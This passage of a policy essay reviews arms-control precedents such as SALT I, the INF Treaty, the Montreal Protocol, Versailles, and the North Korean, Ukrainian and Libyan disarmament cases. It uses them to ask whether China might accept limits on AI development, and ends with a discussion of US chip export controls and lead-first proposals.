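Each side could add submarine launchers above its starting number only by retiring one older launcher for each new one, so the combined totals could not grow much. The Soviet total was about 38% higher than the American one.

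The United States accepted this mainly because the agreement left out the weapons in which the Americans were ahead. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The Americans had begun to deploy missiles that could send several warheads to different targets, and the Soviets had not. The agreement also did not make the United States cancel any launchers it was about to build. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which seems to be a government briefing paper, explains that the next American missile submarine could not be ready before 1978 even with maximum effort. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 of the modern type within five years.

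Whether the terms look unequal therefore depends on what they are compared with. According to 1972 testimony reproduced by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), supporters compared the ceilings with the forces they expected after five years without an agreement, rather than with the levels at the start of the talks. By that measure, the agreement halted Soviet momentum. Critics looked at the numbers the agreement allowed, and could also point to throw weight, the payload a missile force can carry, which the agreement did not directly limit. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* record a later estimate that Soviet ICBMs had a four-to-one advantage in throw weight.

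In a briefing published by CVCE (2003), an American official said the government had "always rejected" the argument that it had agreed to numerical inferiority. The Soviet government thought it was the side at a disadvantage. Its negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said the higher submarine ceiling "only partially compensates" for American submarine bases abroad and for the missile submarines of America's allies. The United States rejected this reasoning but kept the ceiling.

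Each side monitored the other with satellites and other remote means, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately conceal anything. They took disputes to a joint commission.

The agreement's short duration made the inequality easier for Washington to accept. In his letter submitting the agreement to Nixon, Secretary of State William Rogers called it "limited in scope and time" (U.S. State Department, 1972). The American delegation also warned that if no fuller agreement followed within five years, the United States might have grounds to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the two countries had signed on the same day. This warning gave Washington some leverage if the inequality seemed likely to become permanent.

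Many senators were still unhappy. According to an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), the administration, hoping to mollify its critics, backed Senator Henry Jackson's proposal to make equal numbers of launchers a goal of the next round of talks. Congress approved the agreement that September in *Public Law 92-448* (1972), which included Jackson's request that no future treaty limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

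American negotiators then tried to balance one inequality with another. In a press briefing archived at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, an official recalls that in July 1974 they discussed extending the Interim Agreement for two or three years and letting the United States have more missiles with multiple warheads. The talks made some progress, but the negotiators struggled to decide how many extra warheads would make up for a given shortage of missiles. In November, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev settled on equal totals instead. Their joint statement, also archived there, bases the next treaty on "equality and equal security".

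The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, and both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated. In 1979 they signed SALT II, which set equal ceilings. The Senate never approved that treaty, but by then the unequal limits had served their purpose of stopping the growth in launchers while the two sides worked on a more lasting agreement.

### Twice as many missiles for the same zero

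The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The limit was zero for both countries. The Soviet Union had to destroy more missiles only because it had more of them, and by the 1991 deadline it had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846.

The treaty also set an equal limit for both sides during the reductions. After 29 months, each side's deployed longer-range missiles could carry no more than 180 warheads. That allowed 60 Soviet SS-20s, which had three warheads each, or 180 single-warhead American missiles. Moscow therefore had to make larger cuts in the first stage, but neither side could keep more than 180 of these warheads deployed while it waited for the other to finish.

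In return, the United States gave up its Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could strike Soviet territory within minutes. The Soviet Union had refused an earlier version of the deal in 1981, when President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of new American missiles in Europe if Moscow dismantled the missiles it already had. Moscow would have given up existing weapons in exchange for planned ones. It agreed to eliminate its missiles only after the American ones had arrived and both sides had missiles to destroy. By then Gorbachev had also come to power, and he wanted better relations and lower military spending.

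Satellites alone could not verify such a treaty. The two governments exchanged lists of missiles and sites, watched each other destroy the weapons, and made short-notice inspections for 13 years. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, partly because it made a permitted missile that resembled the SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States also complained that China, which was not a party to the treaty, had meanwhile built up a large force of such missiles. In 2019 the United States withdrew, and the treaty ended after 31 years. The uneven cuts at the beginning had nothing to do with its collapse, because once the extra Soviet missiles were gone, both countries were under the same limit.

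### Ten more years for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The original text required rich countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could meet each requirement ten years later, as long as they stayed below that amount.

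The allowance of 0.3 kilograms per person was generous for a large country. China could have used more than 300,000 tonnes a year, about as much as the United States used in 1986. Nevertheless, the US Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0. American officials expected the health benefits to far exceed the costs, and American chemical companies were developing substitutes that they hoped to sell. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a producer could not escape the rules by moving to one of them.

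The delay was not enough for China and India, which at first did not join. They wanted help with the cost of switching to other chemicals. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, with 160 million dollars for its first three years and another 80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The members also replaced the planned cuts with complete phase-outs, and eventually set the deadlines for CFCs at 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones.

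Governments report their production and trade each year, and a committee deals with those that miss their targets. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although declared production was close to zero, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol, which is still in force. It has lasted partly because rich countries had made most of their cuts by the time poorer countries' first limits began, and because poorer countries received money and technology to help them comply.

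The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 divided countries in a similar way for greenhouse gases, but the result in the United States was different. Industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012. The American target was 7% below the 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no numerical limits and no date by which they had to accept any.

In July 1997, before negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol ended, the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, objecting to the exemption for China and India and to the cost to the American economy.

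The Senate's condition would also have ruled out a ten-year delay like Montreal's, so the lack of a date for developing countries cannot fully explain the American refusal. Cutting emissions from fossil fuels was likely to cost far more than replacing CFCs, and it affected almost every industry that competed with China's. Japan and the European Union also competed with China but ratified the protocol, so concern about a competitor was not decisive everywhere. But even senators who disagreed about the climate agreed that the United States should not restrain itself while a competitor carried on. That refusal makes it hard to expect China to accept a similar arrangement in AI.

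### Limits on both sides

The Washington treaty and SALT I set different limits for different parties, the INF Treaty required uneven cuts to reach the same limit, and the Montreal Protocol set different deadlines. None of them let one party develop the technology freely while the other stopped. Hughes offered to scrap American ships along with Japanese ones, whereas Baruch offered no early halt to American bomb-making.

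A limit on both sides makes a broken promise less dangerous. If the United States had resumed building battleships in 1925, Japan would still have had a large fleet, working shipyards and experienced crews, and could have started building again too. In the earlier example, the rival needed trust of 0.5 because cheating by the other side would cut its chance of winning from 30% to 10%. Suppose that under an unequal ceiling, cheating would cut it only to 27%. If a kept deal is still worth 0.5, the rival needs trust of only (0.30 − 0.27) / (0.50 − 0.27), or about 13%.

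A state can therefore accept a lower limit than its opponent's, even if it would never trust that opponent enough to stop first. For the same reason, Japan's acceptance of a lower limit in 1922 is weak evidence that China would halt its AI development while American companies continued. It is better evidence that China might accept an agreement capping both countries' computing power at different levels.

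The precedents are limited even for that purpose. The Washington ratio roughly matched existing fleets, and the SALT ceilings froze launchers already in place or under construction. Neither agreement required the side with the lower number to fall much further behind. A leader that used an agreement to widen its lead would be asking for more than Hughes did.

### The problem of counting

One could object that these agreements worked because they limited physical things, such as ships, missiles and refrigerants, and that research isn't physical. Officials could list every battleship in the Washington treaty by name and tonnage, but nobody can make a similar list of ideas or be sure that a small team hasn't found a better way to train a model.

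Counting was harder in the older cases than this suggests. Japan built heavy cruisers well over the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons and reported them as complying. In SALT I, the two sides agreed not to enlarge missile silos "significantly", then had to agree separately that this meant by no more than 10 to 15 percent. They never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile, so the United States issued its own definition and hoped the Soviet Union would respect it.

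Negotiators limited what they could see, even when it was only a rough measure of what worried them. SALT I capped launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines, although the warheads would do the damage. An AI agreement could similarly limit large data centres or advanced chips, which are physical and fairly hard to hide, without restricting research.

The weakness of this approach is that states put more effort into whatever remains unlimited. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow 2022) argues that arms control typically moves competition elsewhere rather than ending it. After 1922 the naval powers competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. After 1972 both superpowers added warheads to the missiles they were allowed to keep. Similarly, AI developers short of chips would probably try harder to get more out of each one.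 If they succeeded, a five-to-three ratio in computing power could soon correspond to a very different ratio in capability, and neither government could easily tell which had gained.

This is a more serious problem for an unequal agreement than for a complete ban. A country that accepts the lower number needs to know what it gets in exchange, as Katō did when he weighed ten percentage points of tonnage against the bases at Guam and in the Philippines. In 1974 American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many multiple-warhead missiles were worth a given number of launchers, although they could count the launchers on both sides. AI negotiators would have to weigh chips against algorithms without a reliable count of the algorithms.

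## When weaker or defeated states stopped alone

The agreements of 1922, 1972 and 1987 required both the stronger and the weaker party to give something up. It is rarer for one side to stop while the other carries on. Germany disarmed under the Treaty of Versailles while its former enemies kept large forces. North Korea froze its reactors in 1994, Ukraine shipped out the last Soviet warheads on its soil in 1996, and Libya began giving up its weapons programmes in 2003. In the last three cases, the nuclear powers they negotiated with kept their own arsenals.

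### Germany disarms in advance

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, abolished conscription and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. In the opening words of Part V, Germany undertook to observe these limits to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations" (Harvard Law School Library, *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses*, 1919). The treaty presented German disarmament as a first step toward limiting every nation's arms, but it set no date for the other nations to follow.

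The U.S. State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, part of an annotated edition of the Treaty of Versailles, records that the German delegation offered to give up conscription if other states did so within two years and if Germany could join the League of Nations at once as an equal. The Allies replied that they too saw their demands as "first steps" towards general reductions, but that Germany had started the growth in armaments and must disarm "in advance of the Allied and Associated Powers". They compromised only on the pace, allowing 200,000 men for the first three months and later moving the final deadline from March 1920 to January 1921. The German parliament accepted the treaty under threat of invasion and a continuing naval blockade, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses* (1919).

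Allied inspectors stayed until 1927. Germany mostly disarmed, but it also cheated. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004) lists pilots training secretly in the Soviet Union, forbidden weapons and a suspiciously large military budget. French intelligence kept a file on all this, and French delegates threatened several times to publish it.

The general disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, twelve years after the treaty took effect. Germany asked for "equality of rights", and a memorandum from that summer, published by the U.S. State Department, explains what it meant. Germany preferred that the other states reduce their arms to its own level. If they would not, it wanted the new convention to replace Part V, expire for Germany when it expired for everyone else, and allow Germany any weapon not forbidden to every state. The German government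 was willing to bargain over numbers for the time being, but it was much less flexible about legal status because it refused to remain a "second-class nation".

A deal may have been possible that April. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning proposed doubling the German army to 200,000, with shorter service, and keeping the ban on "offensive" weapons if other countries adopted it too. The British prime minister and the American secretary of state thought this could be the basis of a settlement. The French premier, André Tardieu, stayed away from the talks, saying he had laryngitis, and Brüning lost office a month later. Older histories treat this as the great missed chance. Davies is more sympathetic to France, which would have lost its heavy weapons while Germany doubled its army.

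In 1919 France gave up its demand for a permanent occupation of the Rhineland in return for a British and American pledge to help if Germany attacked. The US Senate did not approve the pledge, and Britain then withdrew as well. French governments were therefore reluctant to disarm without a firm guarantee, which neither Britain nor the United States would give.

Germany walked out in July 1932 and came back after Britain, France and the United States accepted, on 11 December, the goal of "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". Seven weeks later Adolf Hitler became chancellor. A British plan of March 1933 would have given Germany equality in land forces within five years. France asked for a four-year trial of the inspection system first, and Britain agreed. On 14 October the British foreign secretary, John Simon, described a convention lasting perhaps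 eight years, according to Papers Past's *Equality of Arms for Europe*. The first stage might take four years, and the special limits on Germany would end only at the end of the whole period. But Simon insisted that the convention spell out the later disarmament in detail from the start.

The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, favoured the delay. In *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation* (U.S. State Department, 1933), a telegram sent six days before Simon spoke, he wanted Germany to use the first few years to "prove herself stable and pacific". This was reasonable, given that Hitler now governed Germany. But it also meant that Germany, which had disarmed first and waited more than a decade for the others, would have to pass another test before they kept their side of the bargain.

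Germany left the conference and the League on the day of Simon's speech. In its notice of withdrawal, it blamed the highly armed states for failing to carry out their obligation to disarm (Papers Past, *Still Room for Hope*). Simon said in a later speech that recent events had not altered the pledge of equality but did affect "the detailed manner of its fulfilment", a qualification that any government that has disarmed first has reason to fear (Papers Past, *Sense of Positive Alarm*).

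On 16 March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions. The League's Council condemned the breach, with only Denmark abstaining, and Germany called the resolution a new discrimination. Nobody imposed a penalty. Three months after Hitler's announcement, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35% the size of its own.

Hitler's demand for equality was largely a cover. German History in Documents and Images' *Foreign Minister Konstantin von Neurath Justifies Germany’s Withdrawal* describes a government that publicly asked only for equal rights while preparing for a war of conquest. According to ibiblio's *Disarmament Discussions 1932-1934*, George Messersmith, the American consul general in Berlin, reported a month after the walkout that Germany wanted time to rearm. But the grievance was older than Hitler's government, and Brüning had pressed it on moderate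 terms. The grievance also weakened the other side's resolve, because people who half believe that a violator has a case are less likely to risk a war to enforce the rules. In October 1933 some officials in Washington, who were not apologists for Germany, thought that France and Poland had been regrettably slow to meet the disarmament obligations implied at Versailles.

### North Korea's freeze

North Korea, which had not lost a war, got better terms in the Agreed Framework it signed with the United States on 21 October 1994. In 1993 it had announced that it would leave the NPT. Its small reactor at Yongbyon produced plutonium, and it was building two larger ones. Under the agreement it would freeze all three, along with the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel. An American-led consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would supply fuel oil and later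 two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material. South Korea was to pay most of the cost.

The deadlines in the table come from the text in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994), and the outcomes mainly from the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

| Step | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactors and plutonium plant | Within one month | Held until December 2002 |
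| The United States arranges fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year | First delivery within three months | Shipments stopped in November 2002 |
| Both lower barriers to trade and investment | Within three months | Washington eased long-standing sanctions in June 2000 |
| North Korea satisfies inspectors about its past plutonium production | Once much of the reactor project was complete, before key nuclear parts arrived | Never happened |
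| KEDO completes two new reactors | Target date of 2003 | First concrete in August 2002, project abandoned in 2006 |
| North Korea dismantles its old reactors | When the new ones were complete | Never happened |

North Korea moved first, but its first step was easy to reverse. It also kept its used reactor fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States paid to seal the fuel in canisters, but the fuel was not due to leave the country until nuclear parts for the first new reactor began to arrive. A broken promise would therefore have left North Korea in nearly as good a position (p′ in the earlier numerical example) as before the deal (p), so it needed little trust to sign. The United States was careful too, holding back the most important reactor parts until inspectors could account for the plutonium North Korea had already made, which the CIA thought might be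 enough for one or two weapons.

This left the hardest exchange in the middle of the agreement, where each side could wait for the other. Inspectors needed three or four years to reconstruct the history of the programme, so Washington pressed North Korea to let them start early. The agreement did not require North Korea to do so, and the reactors were far behind schedule. As of 2002, the first reactor could not have started running before 2008. Some of the delay followed North Korea's missile test in 1998. American politics also contributed, as Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing.

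The agreement soon collapsed. President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. In October American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. KEDO cut off the oil in November. In December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared that it had left the NPT.

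Both sides had hedged. Most accounts trace the enrichment work to the late 1990s, well before Bush's speech, so North Korea was already preparing a second route to a bomb while its plutonium program was frozen. Some American officials welcomed the discovery. John Bolton, then responsible for arms control at the State Department, later called it "the hammer I had been looking for" to destroy the agreement. Washington could have demanded an end to enrichment while keeping the plutonium freeze, which was still working. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador, concluded in 2003 that without the agreement North Korea might by then have had as many as 100 weapons. Even if that figure is several times too high, the agreement prevented new plutonium production for eight years, a large gain for the little given in exchange, which was some fuel oil and an unfinished construction project.

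Six-country talks began in 2003 and soon centred on which side should act first. In July 2004, three days after an American official urged North Korea to follow Libya's example, the North Korean foreign ministry said it was "a daydream" to think of forcing the country "to lay down arms first" while it and the United States were technically at war, The Washington Times (2004) reported. North Korea instead offered a freeze in return for energy aid, an end to sanctions and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism.

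The talks reached a compromise in September 2005, when the six governments agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action" (U.S. State Department, *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks*, 2005). They had still not agreed which action came first, and Arms Control Wonk (2005) noted that this would have to wait for the November talks. Within a day of the statement, North Korea said it would not dismantle anything until it had a light-water reactor. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. In 2007 and 2008 the two sides exchanged some steps, as North Korea disabled parts of Yongbyon and Washington took the country off the terrorism list. The process then stalled over how to verify North Korea's account of its programme, much as the 1994 agreement had.

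### Ukraine trades warheads for reactor fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, 176 long-range missiles, 44 bombers and about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine, according to Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*. Shorter-range weapons had gone to Russia by mid-1992. Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990, before independence, that the country would be non-nuclear, according to The Kyiv Independent, and in May 1992 Ukraine promised in the Lisbon Protocol to give up the rest. But it wanted to settle the terms first, and its demands grew as relations with Russia worsened.

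Ukraine claimed to own "all components" of the warheads, wording that avoided calling them weapons. Russia's chief negotiator wrote in *Russia in Global Affairs* that in January 1993 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, offered to give Ukraine security guarantees before it ratified the relevant treaties, but that they would take effect only after ratification. By September the bilateral talks had failed, and the United States joined the negotiations.

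The three presidents signed a settlement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Under its annex, in the National Security Archive's *Trilateral Statement* (1994), Russia had ten months to supply power-station fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine had the same ten months to send Russia at least 200 warheads. Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle them. The official summary in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994) calls these "simultaneous actions". The first batch was about a ninth of the arsenal, so Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads if the fuel had not come. Ukraine also expected about a billion dollars from the uranium in its warheads, according to Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*. The newspaper gave seven years as the limit for the whole process, but the last warheads left on 1 June 1996.

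The exchange of goods worked well, but Ukraine had also asked for protection, which, unlike goods, could not be delivered in batches. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. Ukraine completed its side of the bargain in 1996, while Russia had to keep its promise for as long as the two countries were neighbours. Russia broke that promise by annexing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) says that the other signatories did too little to stop Russia.

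Many people have concluded that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should, because only a nuclear deterrent would reliably keep Russia out. But it is doubtful that Ukraine had a usable deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads, and those on its soil would eventually have needed replacing. The missiles were built to reach North America, so they were poorly suited to many targets in neighbouring Russia.

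Ukraine might have overcome these obstacles in time. It had physical custody of the warheads, experienced missile engineers and a factory that had built some of the most powerful Soviet missiles. With a few years and a lot of money, it could probably have taken control of some weapons, perhaps starting with those for its bombers. But its economy was collapsing, it depended on Russia for gas and reactor fuel, and Washington and Moscow would both have opposed the attempt, possibly by force. Ukraine therefore gave up the chance to develop a deterrent rather than a working one. That chance was of little use in 1994, though it might have been very valuable by 2014 if Ukraine could have survived the years in between.

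### Libya surrenders its programme

On 19 December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. President Bush said the decision could open the way to better relations, the Arms Control Association reported in *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program*. Aircraft carried 55,000 pounds of equipment to the United States in 2004, and NTI reports that the nuclear dismantlement was completed and verified that year.

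Libya received some concessions while it was still dismantling its weapons programs, although it is the standard example of a state that gave up everything before it received anything. The United States lifted its travel ban in February 2004, most trade sanctions in April and others in September, but kept Libya on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until 2006. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, also got a visit to Paris and a French deal worth $10 billion. But Libya gave up its equipment within months in return for a relationship that was supposed to last for years, and after 2004 it had no comparable concession left to withhold.

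Libya was not close to having a nuclear weapon when it gave up its programme. It had bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but FAS's *Libya Special Weapons* describes its technical base as extremely limited. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* notes that scholars have long debated Gaddafi's motives and timing. Their explanations include the invasion of Iraq, the cost of sanctions and the programme's poor progress.

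In early 2011 Libyans rebelled, and Gaddafi's forces moved to crush them. American strikes began on 19 March under a Security Council resolution, to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, according to AFRICOM's *Statement Regarding Use of Force in Libya* (2011). Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. The governments that intervened had a new reason to attack, and Libya had no nuclear weapon to deter them. They had not planned in 2003 to disarm Libya and then attack it, but that would hardly reassure another government deciding whether to disarm.

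### What made stopping possible

Each of these states was much weaker than those asking it to stop, and none was a close competitor in a race. Germany had been a close competitor until 1918, but it disarmed only after a lost war, a blockade and the threat of occupation. It faced invasion if it refused to sign, so it signed despite having little faith in the promise that other states would disarm too.

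The other three had less to lose than their official capabilities suggested. Libya had bought machines it could barely use. Ukraine could not fire its missiles and badly needed fuel and foreign money. North Korea's reactors did matter to it, which is probably why it agreed only to pause them. As in the earlier arithmetic, having little to lose or being able to restart made it easier to stop first. A state close behind the leader that cannot easily restart has neither advantage.

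The compensation was modest in every case. Ukraine received fuel, money and a memorandum, and North Korea received oil. It never included a formal guarantee of defence like those that helped West Germany and Japan accept the NPT.

If a weaker state could easily restart, stopping was safer for it, but the leading state had less assurance that the halt would last. North Korea felt safe enough to freeze its program because it could restart, and eight years later it did. Libya and Ukraine could not easily rebuild, so their disarmament lasted, but it left them without leverage over the other side. A change of government often decided what happened next. Boris Yeltsin signed the Budapest Memorandum, and Vladimir Putin violated it. Bill Clinton's administration negotiated the Agreed Framework, and George W. Bush's let it collapse. In Germany's case, the government changed in the state that had stopped.

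### Lesson or excuse?

The US government hoped that Libya's example would persuade other states to disarm. Wolfsthal (2004), a proliferation specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, warned in February 2004 that it could also discourage North Korea from disarming if the rewards came too slowly. Gaddafi's fall later did far more to undermine the example than the pace of sanctions relief did.

In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been "used as an invasion tactic to disarm the country", disguised by sweet words about security guarantees and better relations. PRI's *North Korea* (2011) reported the statement and a reply from Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its renunciation of nuclear weapons.

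*Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011), an article on the specialist website 38 North, described how events in Libya would look from Pyongyang. In that view, Mikhail Gorbachev had ended the arms race and lost the Soviet Union, Saddam Hussein had submitted to surveillance and lost Iraq, and now Gaddafi was meeting the same fate. The article predicted that anyone in the North Korean elite who still favoured a deal would keep quiet.

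The argument came up again in 2018, before the first meeting between President Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. Bolton, by then national security adviser, said the administration was looking at "the Libya model", meaning quick disarmament before any concessions. On 16 May North Korea's first vice foreign minister, Kim Kye Gwan, replied that his country would lose interest in talks if Washington tried to force "our unilateral nuclear abandonment" (official English text, Korea Policy Institute, *Press Statement by Kim Kye Gwan*, 2018).

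The next day Trump played down the Libya model but warned that North Korea would meet Libya's fate if it did not make a deal. On 21 May Vice President Mike Pence said that Kim Jong Un's government could end like Gaddafi's. *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning* (Davenport and Atlas, 2018) reports that Trump seemed not to realise that Bolton was talking about 2003. Bolton had held up Libya as an example for North Korea to follow, but Trump and Pence used it as a threat, which left Kim little reason to think that complying would keep him safe.

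Later that month Kim Kye Gwan spoke in favour of solving problems one at a time, in phases. The summit went ahead, but a second one failed in 2019 because the two sides disagreed over how much sanctions relief North Korea should get for closing Yongbyon.

There is good reason to think North Korea was using Libya as an excuse. It had rejected the Libyan path in January 2004, seven years before the bombing of Libya, when a spokesman said that expecting a change in its position was "as foolish as expecting a shower from a clear sky", according to UPI (2004). By 2011 it had tested two nuclear bombs. Gaddafi's death cannot have caused a policy that was already in place, just as the broken promise of general disarmament did not make Hitler want war.

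The familiar list of states attacked after disarming is also selective. Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up Soviet warheads on terms similar to Ukraine's, and South Africa dismantled its own bombs, but none of the three was later invaded. Ukraine's case is the hardest to dismiss, because Russia attacked it after promising not to and taking its warheads.

Events in Libya probably hardened North Korea's position without creating it, and they did not end its interest in smaller trades. In February 2012, less than a year after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear tests and enrichment at Yongbyon in return for American food aid. The deal collapsed within weeks, when North Korea announced a satellite launch. Before and after the bombing, it was sometimes willing to pause part of its programme for something it received at about the same time, but it consistently refused to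 hand over the whole programme first and wait for the benefits.

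## Proposals to hold back Chinese AI while American work continues

No government appears to have formally asked another to stop developing AI while continuing its own work. The United States restricts what China can buy, which slows Chinese developers but does not require them to agree to anything. When American officials described their AI talks with China in 2026, they mentioned testing methods and warnings of accidents, not a halt. The proposals closest to a one-sided halt come from researchers and one American AI company, and most of them would keep China behind rather than stop its AI development.

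### Chip controls as restraint without agreement

The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019. It banned exports of its most advanced AI chips there in 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years. In November 2026 the best American AI chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

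The controls set no condition that China could meet to have them lifted, and they do not limit American developers. In Schelling's terms, they are closer to brute force than to coercion because they do not need China's cooperation. Washington therefore does not have to make Beijing a credible promise. China has also made no promise about how it will use chips, so it can do what it likes with any it makes, rents or smuggles.

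The chip controls do hinder Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He has also said that the restrictions make Chinese companies use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, cites an estimate that Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

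Chinese companies have also found ways around the rules. Anthropic's paper mentions that the United States charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites a newspaper report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law did not prevent this because it covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

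On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to block China's indirect access to American AI. Its new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule also requires more licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

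Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a few days later that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, although he thought they were probably many years behind. Anthropic also sees little evidence that Chinese chips will soon compete with American ones. If they eventually do, the controls will lose most of their effect, and Washington will have less to offer by relaxing them.

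### Get ahead first, then talk

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known plan for using an American lead in AI to secure an agreement. His essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicted that developers could build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, by about the end of the decade. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets much better, build their largest data centres in the United States or allied democracies, and eventually work within a government-led project.

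Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would offer China a deal only once it was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence. China would accept a non-proliferation regime and give up its own attempt at superintelligence. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Aschenbrenner thought an earlier treaty was unrealistic because either side could break out of it too quickly. He expected Beijing to accept the later offer because by then it would know it could not win. He also wanted the United States to use some of its lead to work on safety, which would be possible with a lead of a year or two but not two months.

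Under this plan, China would have to rely on the American promise when it was least able to enforce it. If China had no chance of winning, it might still accept, since it would have little to lose. But Beijing could read the plan in 2024, and a government that expects to face such terms in a few years has good reason to speed up, steal what it can or attack the American project before the lead becomes decisive. Aschenbrenner saw part of this danger, and he meant his offer partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage.

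Anthropic's May 2026 paper follows a similar order but ends without a deal. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. They would also act against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The company accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

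The paper does not ask China to stop developing AI or American developers to slow down. It describes a future in which Chinese developers match 2028 American capabilities in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but believes such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". The paper does not specify how large the American lead should be before the United States begins to relax the controls.

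Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager took the NPT as their model in *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that "non-proliferation+", which combines limits on who may have a technology with shared rules on its use, is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology that has a strong historical precedent. States that already had the most advanced AI would keep it and follow the shared rules, and other states would agree not to acquire it.

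The effect on China would depend on whether negotiators counted it among the leading states. If they did, as the Soviet Union was under the NPT, the regime would restrain third countries and leave the United States and China free to race each other within the rules on use. China might well welcome that. If they counted only the United States, they would be asking China to accept the position that India refused in 1968, and China has a much stronger programme than India had then.

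### Slowing at home while holding China back

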